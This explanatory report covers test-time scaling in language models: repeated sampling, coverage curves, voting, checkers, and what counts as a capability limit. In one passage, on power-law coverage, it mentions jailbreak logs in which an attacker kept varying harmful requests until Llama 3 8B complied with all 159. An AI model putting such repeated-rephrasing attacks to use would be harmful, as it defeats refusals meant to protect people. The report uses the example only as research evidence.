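# Can more computation at answer time overcome the limits of a trained language model?

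## How a model answers, and what a limit on its ability could mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of writing well. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Then training stops and people use the model. A larger model or more training can produce better answers. Users can also get better answers from the same model by spending more computation on each question, such as by asking it many times, having it write out long reasoning, or searching among partial solutions. Researchers call this test-time scaling or inference-time scaling, where "test time" means when the model is used rather than trained.

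Whether extra computation can overcome a model's limits depends on what counts as a limit. Almost nothing would count under the obvious definition, a problem that the model literally cannot solve.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: the chance that this token comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the draw produces a special stop token or the text reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole answer $y_1 \dots y_n$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product, which Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, write out by the chain rule:

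$$p(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{n-1})$$

A trained model defines a probability distribution over texts, and an answer is one sample from it. A model asked the same question twice can give a wrong answer and then a right one. How much the samples vary depends partly on settings outside the network. A low "temperature" makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so a second try normally repeats the first. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens entirely.

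The weights stay fixed throughout this process, and only the text changes. If a user corrects a chatbot and the next reply is better, the correction has become part of the input, but the network has not changed. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish test-time scaling from test-time learning, in which a system in use also updates its weights or some other lasting state. They add that many newer systems mix the two. The question in this report concerns models whose weights stay fixed during use.

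### Ways of spending more computation

The simplest way to use more computation at answer time is to ask the model the same question again. An *attempt* is one complete answer, sampled independently of the model's other answers to the same question. *Single-attempt accuracy* (called pass@1 in the literature) is the chance that one attempt is correct. *Coverage* (pass@k) is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and it never falls as *k* grows.

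However, a user wants only one answer. *Selection* means choosing which answer to return without knowing which attempt is right. *Voting*, also known as self-consistency, selects the most frequent final answer. It needs no outside help, but a program must be able to tell whether answers match, so voting works better for numbers than for essays.

A *checker*, or verifier, is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. It is *exact* if it never accepts a wrong answer and *imperfect* otherwise. A wrong answer that it accepts is a *false positive*. When no checker is available, the alternative may be a *scorer*, or reward model, which is a trained model that grades answers or steps without certifying them. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that returning the top-scored answer from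 a growing number of candidates can make results worse, because more candidates also include more wrong answers that the scorer overrates.

*Tree search* applies computation to incomplete answers. A program extends several partial solutions, evaluates them, and continues only from the promising ones. Accurate evaluation avoids wasting computation on hopeless attempts. But if the program mistakenly drops every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, no further computation on the remaining ones will recover it.

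In revision, the model receives its earlier answer as input, perhaps with a criticism or an error message, and writes a new answer. The attempts are therefore not independent, and an early misunderstanding may persist through every round.

In longer reasoning, the model writes more intermediate work before giving a single answer. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues list the usual methods in *Let Me Think!* (2025): a prompt that asks for step-by-step work, a program that replaces the end-of-text marker with the word "Wait", or training that rewards correct answers and lengthens the reasoning as a by-product. Longer reasoning is *serial* computation, because later steps build on earlier ones, while making many separate attempts is *parallel* computation.

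Tokens are the usual measure of answer-time computation, but equal token counts can mean very different waiting times. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a single text the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. A chip that works on eight attempts at once fetches the weights once for all eight. In the rough model in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), Nvidia's H100 can process about 295 texts in parallel before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Serial steps can't share a fetch this way, because each has to wait for the one before.

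### Four ways to fail

A wrong answer does not by itself show which of these methods would help, if any. It can arise in four quite different situations.

A model may fail a problem because it produces the right answer only rarely. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave a small model of 1.5 billion weights hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two linked points may share a colour. The model was right 12% of the time on a single attempt, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle it found a correct colouring for every one. Because a program can check each colouring link by link, repeated attempts are enough to solve these puzzles.

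Or the right answer may be so rare that no practical budget reaches it. In Wu and colleagues' tables, the same model has no accepted answer on 841 of 3,404 questions, at budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 attempts each. These failures don't prove that its chance of success is zero. After *n* attempts without a success, a success rate as high as about 3/*n* is still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence, a rule that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses to set its threshold for treating a problem as out of reach. For 8,192 failures, the bound is roughly one in 2,700. How rare an answer must be to count as out of reach therefore depends on the budget, and changes as tokens get cheaper.

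Sometimes a model produces the right answer but the selection method fails to pick it. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right number and 45% give one particular wrong number. Twenty attempts will almost certainly include a right one, but a vote will tend to return the wrong one, and more attempts make that more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that the accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a more general argument. Suppose a model produces the same spread of attempts on two problems with different correct answers. A selection rule that sees only the attempts will behave the same way on both, so whatever favours the right answer on one works against it on the other. More attempts do not help,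 because they give no information about which problem it is. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test, a proof check or a reviewer with relevant knowledge. A test must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Galanti and colleagues had models write their own tests for programs, the main problem on one benchmark, BigCodeBench, was that right and wrong programs passed the same tests.

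Finally, the problem may need more steps than the model can perform, or more facts than it has. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent operations it can perform before it produces a token. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, so working on them in parallel is faster, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so parallel work helps little. Writing out its reasoning lets the model perform more dependent operations, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers.

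Mirtaheri and colleagues make the point exact for one puzzle. The solver gets a scrambled list of the links in two separate paths, each *L* links long, and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. In their idealised version of reasoning, each step looks up the neighbours of one point. A solver can always get the answer with *L* − 1 lookups, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer its chance is exactly one half, and a majority vote over a thousand such attempts does no better. Real models are messier than this, and Liu and colleagues concede that their own claims concern the general case of a problem, while particular instances may have shortcuts and an approximate answer may be good enough.

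Missing facts are harder to overcome, because no amount of reasoning can derive an obscure person's year of birth. Two hundred guesses could cover every year in two centuries, but only someone who already knows the year can tell which guess is right.

### Why "impossible" is the wrong test

A language model usually has some chance of producing a correct answer, even to a very hard problem, so its limit can't simply be defined as the set of problems it could never solve. The network's last operation, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never zero. Every token therefore gets some probability, and so does every finite text, as Wu and colleagues note, including proofs that no one has found. Exceptions include texts beyond the maximum length and texts containing tokens that the sampling settings have removed.

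Getting a question right at least once in many attempts is weak evidence of ability when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights on a set of probability questions that had only 30 different answers among them. The model got every question right at least once within 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those 30 answers would have done the same.

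With an exact checker, though, blind luck becomes a method. One need not know any mathematics to prove a theorem, as Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, observe: list all possible proofs and check each until one passes. If a proof exists, the procedure finds it. The price is time exponential in the length of the solution. An answer of *n* bits is one of $2^n$ possibilities, so for a 100-bit answer, which is about as much information as thirty random decimal digits, the list has

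$$2^{100} \approx 1.27 \times 10^{30}$$

entries, and a blind search goes through half of them on average. For scale, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that traffic through Google's programming interfaces had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. If every one of those tokens were a separate try, the full list would take about 75 trillion years.

Training reduces the number of answers a model has to try. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* on each attempt, finding it takes 1/*p* attempts on average, which is comparable to a blind search over $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A model that finds a particular 100-bit answer once in a million attempts has therefore reduced a 100-bit search to about 20 bits, which cuts the work by a factor of about $2^{80}$. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up training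 data can bring equals the information the data share with the solution. Their theory assumes a checker, and they admit that most real problems do not come with one.

The number of steps is not an absolute barrier either, as long as the model can keep writing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a single prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, its weights unchanged, correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate any computer. Lewandowski and colleagues did the same with Meta's Llama 4 and a set of 1,857 rules, and then with networks that had never been trained. Any of these models could carry out any algorithm if it had unlimited room to write. But someone has to supply the algorithm, and for the untrained networks the researchers also had to train separate encoders and decoders to translate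 the symbols going in and out. A network can therefore be able to run any algorithm in this sense and still be useless for answering questions.

The term *capability limit* is therefore useful only if it means a class of problems that a model with fixed weights fails under a stated procedure and budget. The procedure has to include any help from outside the model, such as a checker, a set of tests, a search program, or an algorithm in the prompt. Hariri and colleagues argue for measuring the whole system this way, including the sampling settings and the stopping rule.

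The outside help can determine which of two models is more capable. Dragoi and colleagues imagine a model A that is right half the time on every problem, and a model B that is always right on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%. With an exact checker and ten attempts at each problem, A solves nearly all of them, while B still solves only half. Without a checker, A is as likely to be wrong as right on any problem, while B at least fails consistently on the same ones. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at or above a chosen rate of reliability, which distinguishes A from B when average accuracy does not.

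### Better than what?

The simplest comparison is with the same model answering once. This isolates the effect of the added procedure, which often includes more than extra computation. For example, if the many attempts were checked against a set of tests and the single attempt was not, some of the gain is due to whoever wrote the tests.

A buyer will care more about the comparison with a larger model that answers once. Galanti and colleagues compared two coding models from the same family. The smaller, with 7 billion weights, made eight attempts, and visible tests were used to select one. The larger, with 32 billion weights, made one attempt. The small model scored 62.7% against 56.6% on BigCodeBench and practically tied on MBPP+, at 77.8% against 77.9%. It used less than a quarter of the memory and finished sooner. A 3-billion-weight model with the same eight attempts still fell short on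 two of the four benchmarks. The large model had neither retries nor tests, so these results show which setup takes less memory and time to run, but not which model could do more with equal help.

On the graph-colouring puzzles where Wu and colleagues' small model scored 12%, a version of the same model with further training scored 96% on a single attempt. With 2,048 attempts, both versions reached 100%. The training therefore added no coverage at that budget, but it made the model reliable for a user who asks only once. Developers also pay for the training once, whereas the original model's extra attempts, and the checking of them, add a cost for every new puzzle.

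## Ten thousand attempts at one problem

The idea of asking a model the same question many times predates 2024. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) systematically measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts, using five sets of problems and fourteen models. The title alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, according to which a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random will eventually type any given text.

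Two of the five sets, GSM8K and MATH, contain word problems with short final answers. GSM8K's are at grade-school level, and MATH's are harder. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. CodeContests has programming-contest problems, each with tests. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects on GitHub. Changing a single file can resolve each issue.

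The first four sets had 128 to 140 problems each. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, each made 10,000 attempts at every problem. The prompt for a problem stayed the same, so the attempts differed only because tokens were sampled randomly.

SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than Llama 3 could take, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, with a program that let the model search and edit the code. Each attempt was a full session of this work, and they stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. The model resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250. The best system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had resolved 43% with one attempt.

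That comparison favours repeated sampling. An issue counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests, while the 43% system submitted only one answer. The tests were also unreliable for 34 of the 300 issues, giving different results on the same code from one run to the next, and for 30 of those even the reference solution sometimes failed. Unreliable tests help repeated sampling because any of the 250 attempts could pass by luck. Brown and colleagues therefore ran the tests for these issues eleven times and used the majority result. They found a similar trend when they excluded the 34 issues.

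Repeated sampling could also be cheap. With the same editing program, five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model resolved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o resolved 24% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. Again, only the DeepSeek result relied on the tests to pick out successful attempts.

All these scores come from 2024 models, which are several generations old, so neither 43% nor 56% is a guide to what AI can do with software now. Models have also improved at school mathematics. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) describes a set of Portuguese high-school exam questions as nearly saturated by current models. The relation between attempts and coverage is less dated than the scores, because most of it follows from arithmetic.

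### The formula for one problem

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a particular problem is correct. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Take a problem that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts, so *p* = 0.001. A thousand attempts give

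$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts produce one success on average. Sometimes they produce two or three, and more than a third of the time they produce none. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.995%. Every further 693 attempts halve the chance of having no success. If the chance of success on each attempt is exactly zero, more attempts don't help.

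The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from attempt to attempt. Bay and Yearick checked this using logs from a small Llama model that had made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, in five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by barely more than chance would produce.

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from a log. Suppose a log holds *N* attempts at a problem, *c* of them correct. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts from the log that contain at least one correct one:

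$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With one success in 10,000 attempts, estimated coverage is 1% at *k* = 100 and 100% at *k* = 10,000. A single success therefore gives a problem full credit at the right-hand end of a coverage curve, where chance also matters most. A problem with a true success rate of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no success in 10,000 attempts, and then looks the same as a problem the model can never solve.

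### Why a benchmark climbs slowly

On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But across whole benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, often rose by roughly equal amounts each time they multiplied the number of attempts by the same factor, over several orders of magnitude. They could fit most of the curves with $\exp(ak^b)$, where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and task. The formula fit the proof problems in MiniF2F-MATH badly.

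Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of difficulty. An invented benchmark shows how this works. Let a quarter of its problems have a success rate of one in 10, a quarter one in 100, a quarter one in 1,000 and a quarter one in 10,000. The formula gives these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
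|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **Whole benchmark** | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

Each row rises from near 0% to near 100% within a few columns. The bottom line of the table gains only 23 to 25 points for each tenfold increase, because by then the easier problems are solved and further gains can come only from harder ones.

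After *k* attempts, a model has almost certainly solved a problem if its success rate per attempt, *p*, is well above 1/*k*, and almost certainly hasn't if *p* is well below 1/*k*. The misses are therefore roughly the problems with *p* below 1/*k*, and how they fall as *k* grows depends on how many problems have success rates that close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the misses fall as $k^{-b}$, which is a power law. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law in the misses implies a density of that form near zero.

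The Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, gives an exact version. Suppose the density of success rates is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Averaging $(1-p)^k$ over it yields

$$1 - \text{coverage}(k) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, k^{-\alpha}$$

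where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the approximation holds for large *k*. Only α, which describes the hard end of the distribution, sets the speed. In the simplest case, α = β = 1, all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally common and the misses are exactly 1/(*k* + 1). It takes 9 attempts to bring them down to 10%, 99 to reach 1% and 999 to reach 0.1%. If every problem instead had a success rate of one half, which is the same average, ten attempts would be enough to get below 0.1%.

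Bay and Yearick note that under a power law, halving the misses requires multiplying the number of attempts by $2^{1/\alpha}$. That factor is 2 if α is 1, 4 if α is 0.5, and 16 if α is 0.25. Each further halving multiplies the already larger number of attempts by the same factor.

Brown and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of α. On MATH, the smaller Llama model had 82.9% coverage at 100 attempts and 98.44% at 10,000. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore cut the share of problems missed from 17.1% to 1.56%, a factor of 11, which corresponds to an α of about 0.52. Each halving of that share took almost four times as many attempts. The estimate is rough because 1.56% of the 128 problems is only two problems.

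Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on logs of the Pythia models, a family built for research, attempting 128 MATH problems. Each problem followed its own exponential curve, while the average followed a power law. They also used logs from jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly varies a harmful request until a model complies. The success rate against the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 rose faster than any power law. This exception is especially good evidence for their account, because all 159 harmful requests succeeded against that model within the budget, so the set contained no very hard cases to slow the average down.

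The effect of training on the exponent is less clear. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) solves a simplified mathematical model in which a learner fits only a linear last layer. With more training examples, the misses fall more steeply in *k*, until the exponent reaches a limit set by the spread of difficulty in the problems themselves. Levi concludes that a developer should spend on training until the exponent stops rising, and on attempts after that. Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves had similar slopes but different starting points, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of the stronger one's attempts. The two results need not conflict, because Brown and colleagues varied model size and Levi varied the amount of training, but the comparison between sizes does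 suggest that a better model's curve can start higher without being steeper.

The hardest problems also make coverage difficult to forecast. A common method plots coverage at small *k* on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that such lines can predict success rates above 100%. One cause is that the early slope depends mostly on problems of middling difficulty, while the later slope depends on the hardest ones. They instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, and give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. With a total of 10,000 attempts across 100 to 200 problems, this predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts per problem more accurately than the older methods. But they assume that every problem has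 a success rate above zero, which a forecast of unlimited progress would need to establish.

### Where sampling found nothing

None of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, solved any CodeContests problem within 10,000 attempts. Size alone does not explain this, because Google's Gemma-2B, with about a sixth as many weights as the largest Pythia, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on less code, but they did not test this.

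Each Pythia model failed all 1.4 million of its attempts at the 140 problems. By the 3/*n* rule, its average success rate over the set was probably below one in 470,000, compared with about one in 5,000 for Gemma-2B. Even if the rate is above zero, a model that succeeds so rarely would need hundreds of thousands of attempts, each with its own test run, to solve one typical problem.

Some failures of this kind come from the experiment's settings. Brown and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 tokens for a program and 512 for a math solution, so a model that needed more tokens could not succeed however many times it tried. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit on answer length in their own experiments, coverage at 64 attempts rose by more than fifty points. Faulty tests can also cause failures. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that rejected solutions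 listed as correct, for instance because the problem allowed several valid outputs and the tests accepted only one.

### Right answers by luck

The Pythia model with 160 million weights could not write one working contest program, yet its coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Such a small model probably did not work out more than half of a set of competition problems. A contest program has to pass a series of tests, whereas a MATH answer counts as correct if the final expression matches the key. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that lucky guesses can inflate coverage at large *k*, because one correct answer earns full credit and nobody assesses the reasoning.

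Dragoi and colleagues' probability questions, with their 30 possible answers, were an extreme case. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Blind guessing would reach only 6% coverage after 64 attempts, but 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. The objection does not apply to formal proofs, because a proof that Lean accepts is valid however the model found it.

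Brown and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the model's reasoning. Of 105 answers to GSM8K problems by the smaller Llama model that were marked correct, three per problem, 96 had valid reasoning. Six had faulty reasoning, and the other three belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. Guessing would matter most on problems the model rarely got right. Among correctly keyed problems that it solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of the 12 answers they read had valid reasoning.

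This is good evidence for the Llama model on grade-school problems, although twelve answers from four problems are a small sample. It does not settle the question for Pythia on MATH, because Pythia was a far weaker model and the problems were harder.

The problem with the incorrect answer key shows how a lucky match can distort a comparison. The task is to find a gambler's average loss over three horse races. The right answer is $3.50, but the key lists $3. The larger Llama model never gave the keyed answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed. The smaller model sometimes gave $3, so it was marked correct for a wrong answer.

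Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, as part of a dispute over whether further training gives a model new abilities. It uses the same formula as ordinary coverage, but counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning.

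Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether such judges detect bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions by two recent models from Alibaba's Qwen family and damaged them in controlled ways. In one version they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning. In another they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the correct final answer. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the untouched solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of those with the changed number. Deleting the last quarter also made little difference. Two of the judges became strict only when the final answer was wrong, an error that could have been found by checking the answer key.

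The judges may still catch the crudest cases, since a baseless guess is a more obvious fault than a single altered number. Requiring the judge's approval lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation and 4.1 points for current models. Because the judges miss planted errors, the smaller drop is not enough to show that newer models guess less, and it remains unknown how much of the coverage measured on final answers alone comes from luck.

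### What a rising curve proves

Blind guessing also raises coverage, so a model's coverage is meaningful only in comparison with that of a guesser given the same number of attempts. A blind guesser would solve practically no programming or formal proof problems, so Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests shows that the model could write correct programs it almost never produced on the first try. The small Pythia model's 57% on MATH is much weaker evidence, because no one has worked out what guessing would score there.

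Even when some attempts are truly correct, a user without a checker may not benefit from them. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or a scorer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

A rising curve also doesn't show that the remaining problems will eventually be solved. Bay and Yearick point out that if the model has no chance of solving some fraction of the problems, coverage levels off below 100% by exactly that fraction. The early part of the curve doesn't show whether this will happen, because problems with a very low success rate look the same there as problems with a success rate of zero.

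## Voting among answers, from school problems to an olympiad

Without a checker, the simplest way to choose among many attempts is voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so correct attempts should agree with each other more often than incorrect ones.

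One of their examples concerns a cyclist who makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, answered 40 when it always took the most likely token, because it subtracted only the first 20 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

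For arithmetic problems the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model eight problems with worked solutions, each ending in "The answer is" and a number, and then the new problem.
2. Sample 40 solutions at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Take the first number after "The answer is" from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the number that occurs most often.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs. The 56.5% is for a single answer at temperature zero, which can be better than a typical sampled answer. On a set of algebra questions, UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, scored 19.7% with one sampled answer, 23.6% with one answer at temperature zero, and 24.9% with a vote among five sampled answers.

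Voting helped weak models much less. UL2's score on GSM8K rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, the model scored zero with and without voting.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability. After they corrected for length, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes. The model gave all its solutions similar probabilities, so the weights carried little information about which were right. The winning answer's share of the vote was more useful, since answers with larger shares were more often correct on GSM8K. A system could therefore decline to answer when the vote is split.

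GSM8K is now too easy to be a good test of voting. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tried voting on 100 of its problems. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98% with one attempt, leaving little to gain. With five votes, GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. Both 78% scores look too low. Bay and Yearick calculate from Brown and colleagues' logs that Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, a much older model, averages 93% on single attempts at GSM8K problems. Mehta cut solutions off at 1,024 tokens and extracted answers by pattern matching, taking the last number in the text if nothing else matched. An unfinished solution could therefore count as a vote for whatever number it had reached, so the changes in score may have little to do with reasoning.

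### Where the vote ends up

Voting settles on the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong, and the proof of this limit is short. Let $p(a)$ be the chance that one attempt at a particular problem ends in the answer $a$. Let $a^*$ be the most likely answer, and let Δ be its lead over the runner-up, so that Δ = 0.1 if their chances are 40% and 30%.

Compare $a^*$ with one rival, $b$. Score each attempt +1 if it gives $a^*$, −1 if it gives $b$, and 0 otherwise. The expected score per attempt is $p(a^*) - p(b)$, which is at least Δ. For $b$ to tie with $a^*$ or beat it after *n* attempts, the average score must be zero or less, and so at least Δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray, gives

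$$P(b \text{ ties with or beats } a^*) \le e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With *m* rivals, the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most *m* times as large. The number of rivals is fixed because answers have a maximum length, while the exponential shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the probability that the vote returns $a^*$ approaches 100%. Accuracy tends to 100% on problems where $a^*$ is right and to zero on the others. Across a benchmark, accuracy tends to the share of problems on which the most common answer is right.

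Two invented problems show how differently this can turn out. On problem A, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its attempts scatter so widely that they hardly ever agree. On problem B, it gives the right answer only 20% of the time, but its errors are spread evenly over eighty wrong answers at 1% each. If a coin toss settles ties, the chances that the vote is right are approximately:

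| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| Problem B | 20% | 59% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| **Average of the two** | 25% | 47% | 60% | 56% | 50% |

On problem A, a few votes help slightly because they eliminate the scattered answers. After that, each large increase in attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Average accuracy on the two problems rises to about 60% and then falls back to 50%, because accuracy on B has nearly stopped improving by 40 attempts, while accuracy on A is still falling. On a benchmark with both kinds of problem, the best number of votes can therefore be well below the most that the available compute allows.

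Bay and Yearick suggest estimating how soon a vote settles from the "effective number of answers", $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, which counts common answers fully and discounts rare ones, but this estimate can mislead. Problem A has about 4 effective answers and B about 21, yet the vote on B settles far sooner. The bound above depends on the square of the top answer's lead. On B the right answer leads every rival by at least 19 points, while the top two answers on A are only 10 points apart.

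### Condorcet's 50%

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a jury choosing between two verdicts. If jurors decide independently and each has a better than 50% chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, but it becomes almost certain to be wrong if each juror's chance is below 50%.

The threshold is 50% because all the wrong votes go to the same verdict. A maths problem has many wrong answers, so the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. A success rate above 50% guarantees that, but 20% can be enough, as in problem B.

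The opposite mistake is to apply Condorcet's theorem to an average over many problems. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 is right on 77% of its attempts at GSM8K. If it had a 77% chance on every problem, the accuracy of a vote would approach 100% as attempts were added. Bay and Yearick found that it levelled off at 87%, although coverage reached 100% within 10,000 attempts. The 77% is an average over problems that the model almost always gets right and others on which it usually gives the same wrong answer.

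The gap is wider for a small model on harder problems. Bay and Yearick's log has 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, at each of 500 MATH problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and barely changed after that, while coverage rose to 88%. On 43% of the problems, then, the log contained a right answer that voting did not select.

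In the same log, voting succeeded on many more problems than Condorcet's condition would suggest. The right answer had an outright majority on only 20% of the problems, but on another 25% it won with fewer than half the votes because the wrong attempts disagreed with each other.

A vote among 40 attempts often uses more attempts than a problem needs. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed vote of 40 with an older method that samples one attempt at a time and stops when the answers agree strongly enough. On 500 MATH problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.8% with an average of 11 attempts and 66.7% with all 40. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the attempts agreed less, so the early-stopping method still used 32 on average, and both methods solved five of the 30 problems. Early stopping saves the most computation on problems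 where the attempts agree, but it doesn't help the model solve more of the others.

### Eight votes on olympiad problems

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3) tested voting on much harder problems. Contestants submitted programs that each had five hours on a single H100 chip to answer 50 problems. Some were as hard as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so lucky guesses were rare.

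Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model made eight attempts at each problem in parallel, at temperature 1.0, and could write and run Python code during each one. If four attempts agreed, the program cancelled the others. The vote gave somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model's token predictions were more certain.

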